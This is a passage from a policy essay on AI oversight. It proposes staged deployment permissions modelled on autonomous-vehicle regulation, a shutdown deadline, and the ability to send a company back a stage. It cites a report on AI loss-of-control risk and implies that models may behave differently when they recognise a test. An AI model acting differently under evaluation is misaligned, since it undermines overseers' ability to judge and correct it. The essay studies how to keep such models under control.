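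An agency therefore needs staff and a quick procedure as well as legal authority. Its power also needs limits, because an agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. For the shutdown duty, a legislature could let the agency shorten the 10-minute deadline by order, but require a public explanation and a waiting period before the agency lengthens it.

Under staged permission, a company starts small and earns the right to expand. California stages permission by test miles, and NHTSA does so through its authorisations for Zoox. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for a similar approach to AI, in which tests before release are necessary but control depends mainly on staged deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation. One advantage is that the evidence comes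 from real use, which a model is less likely to classify as a test.

A small early stage can miss problems that would be frequent at full scale. Suppose a model completes a million tasks for a small group of users without a serious incident. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3 per million. If the full service handles a billion tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 serious incidents daily. The regulator would therefore need several stages, each perhaps ten times larger than the last. They would have to begin before public release, because the Mythos 5 incident happened during testing. The regulator must also be able to send a company back a stage, which is possible when the model runs on the developer's own servers but not when anyone can download its weights.
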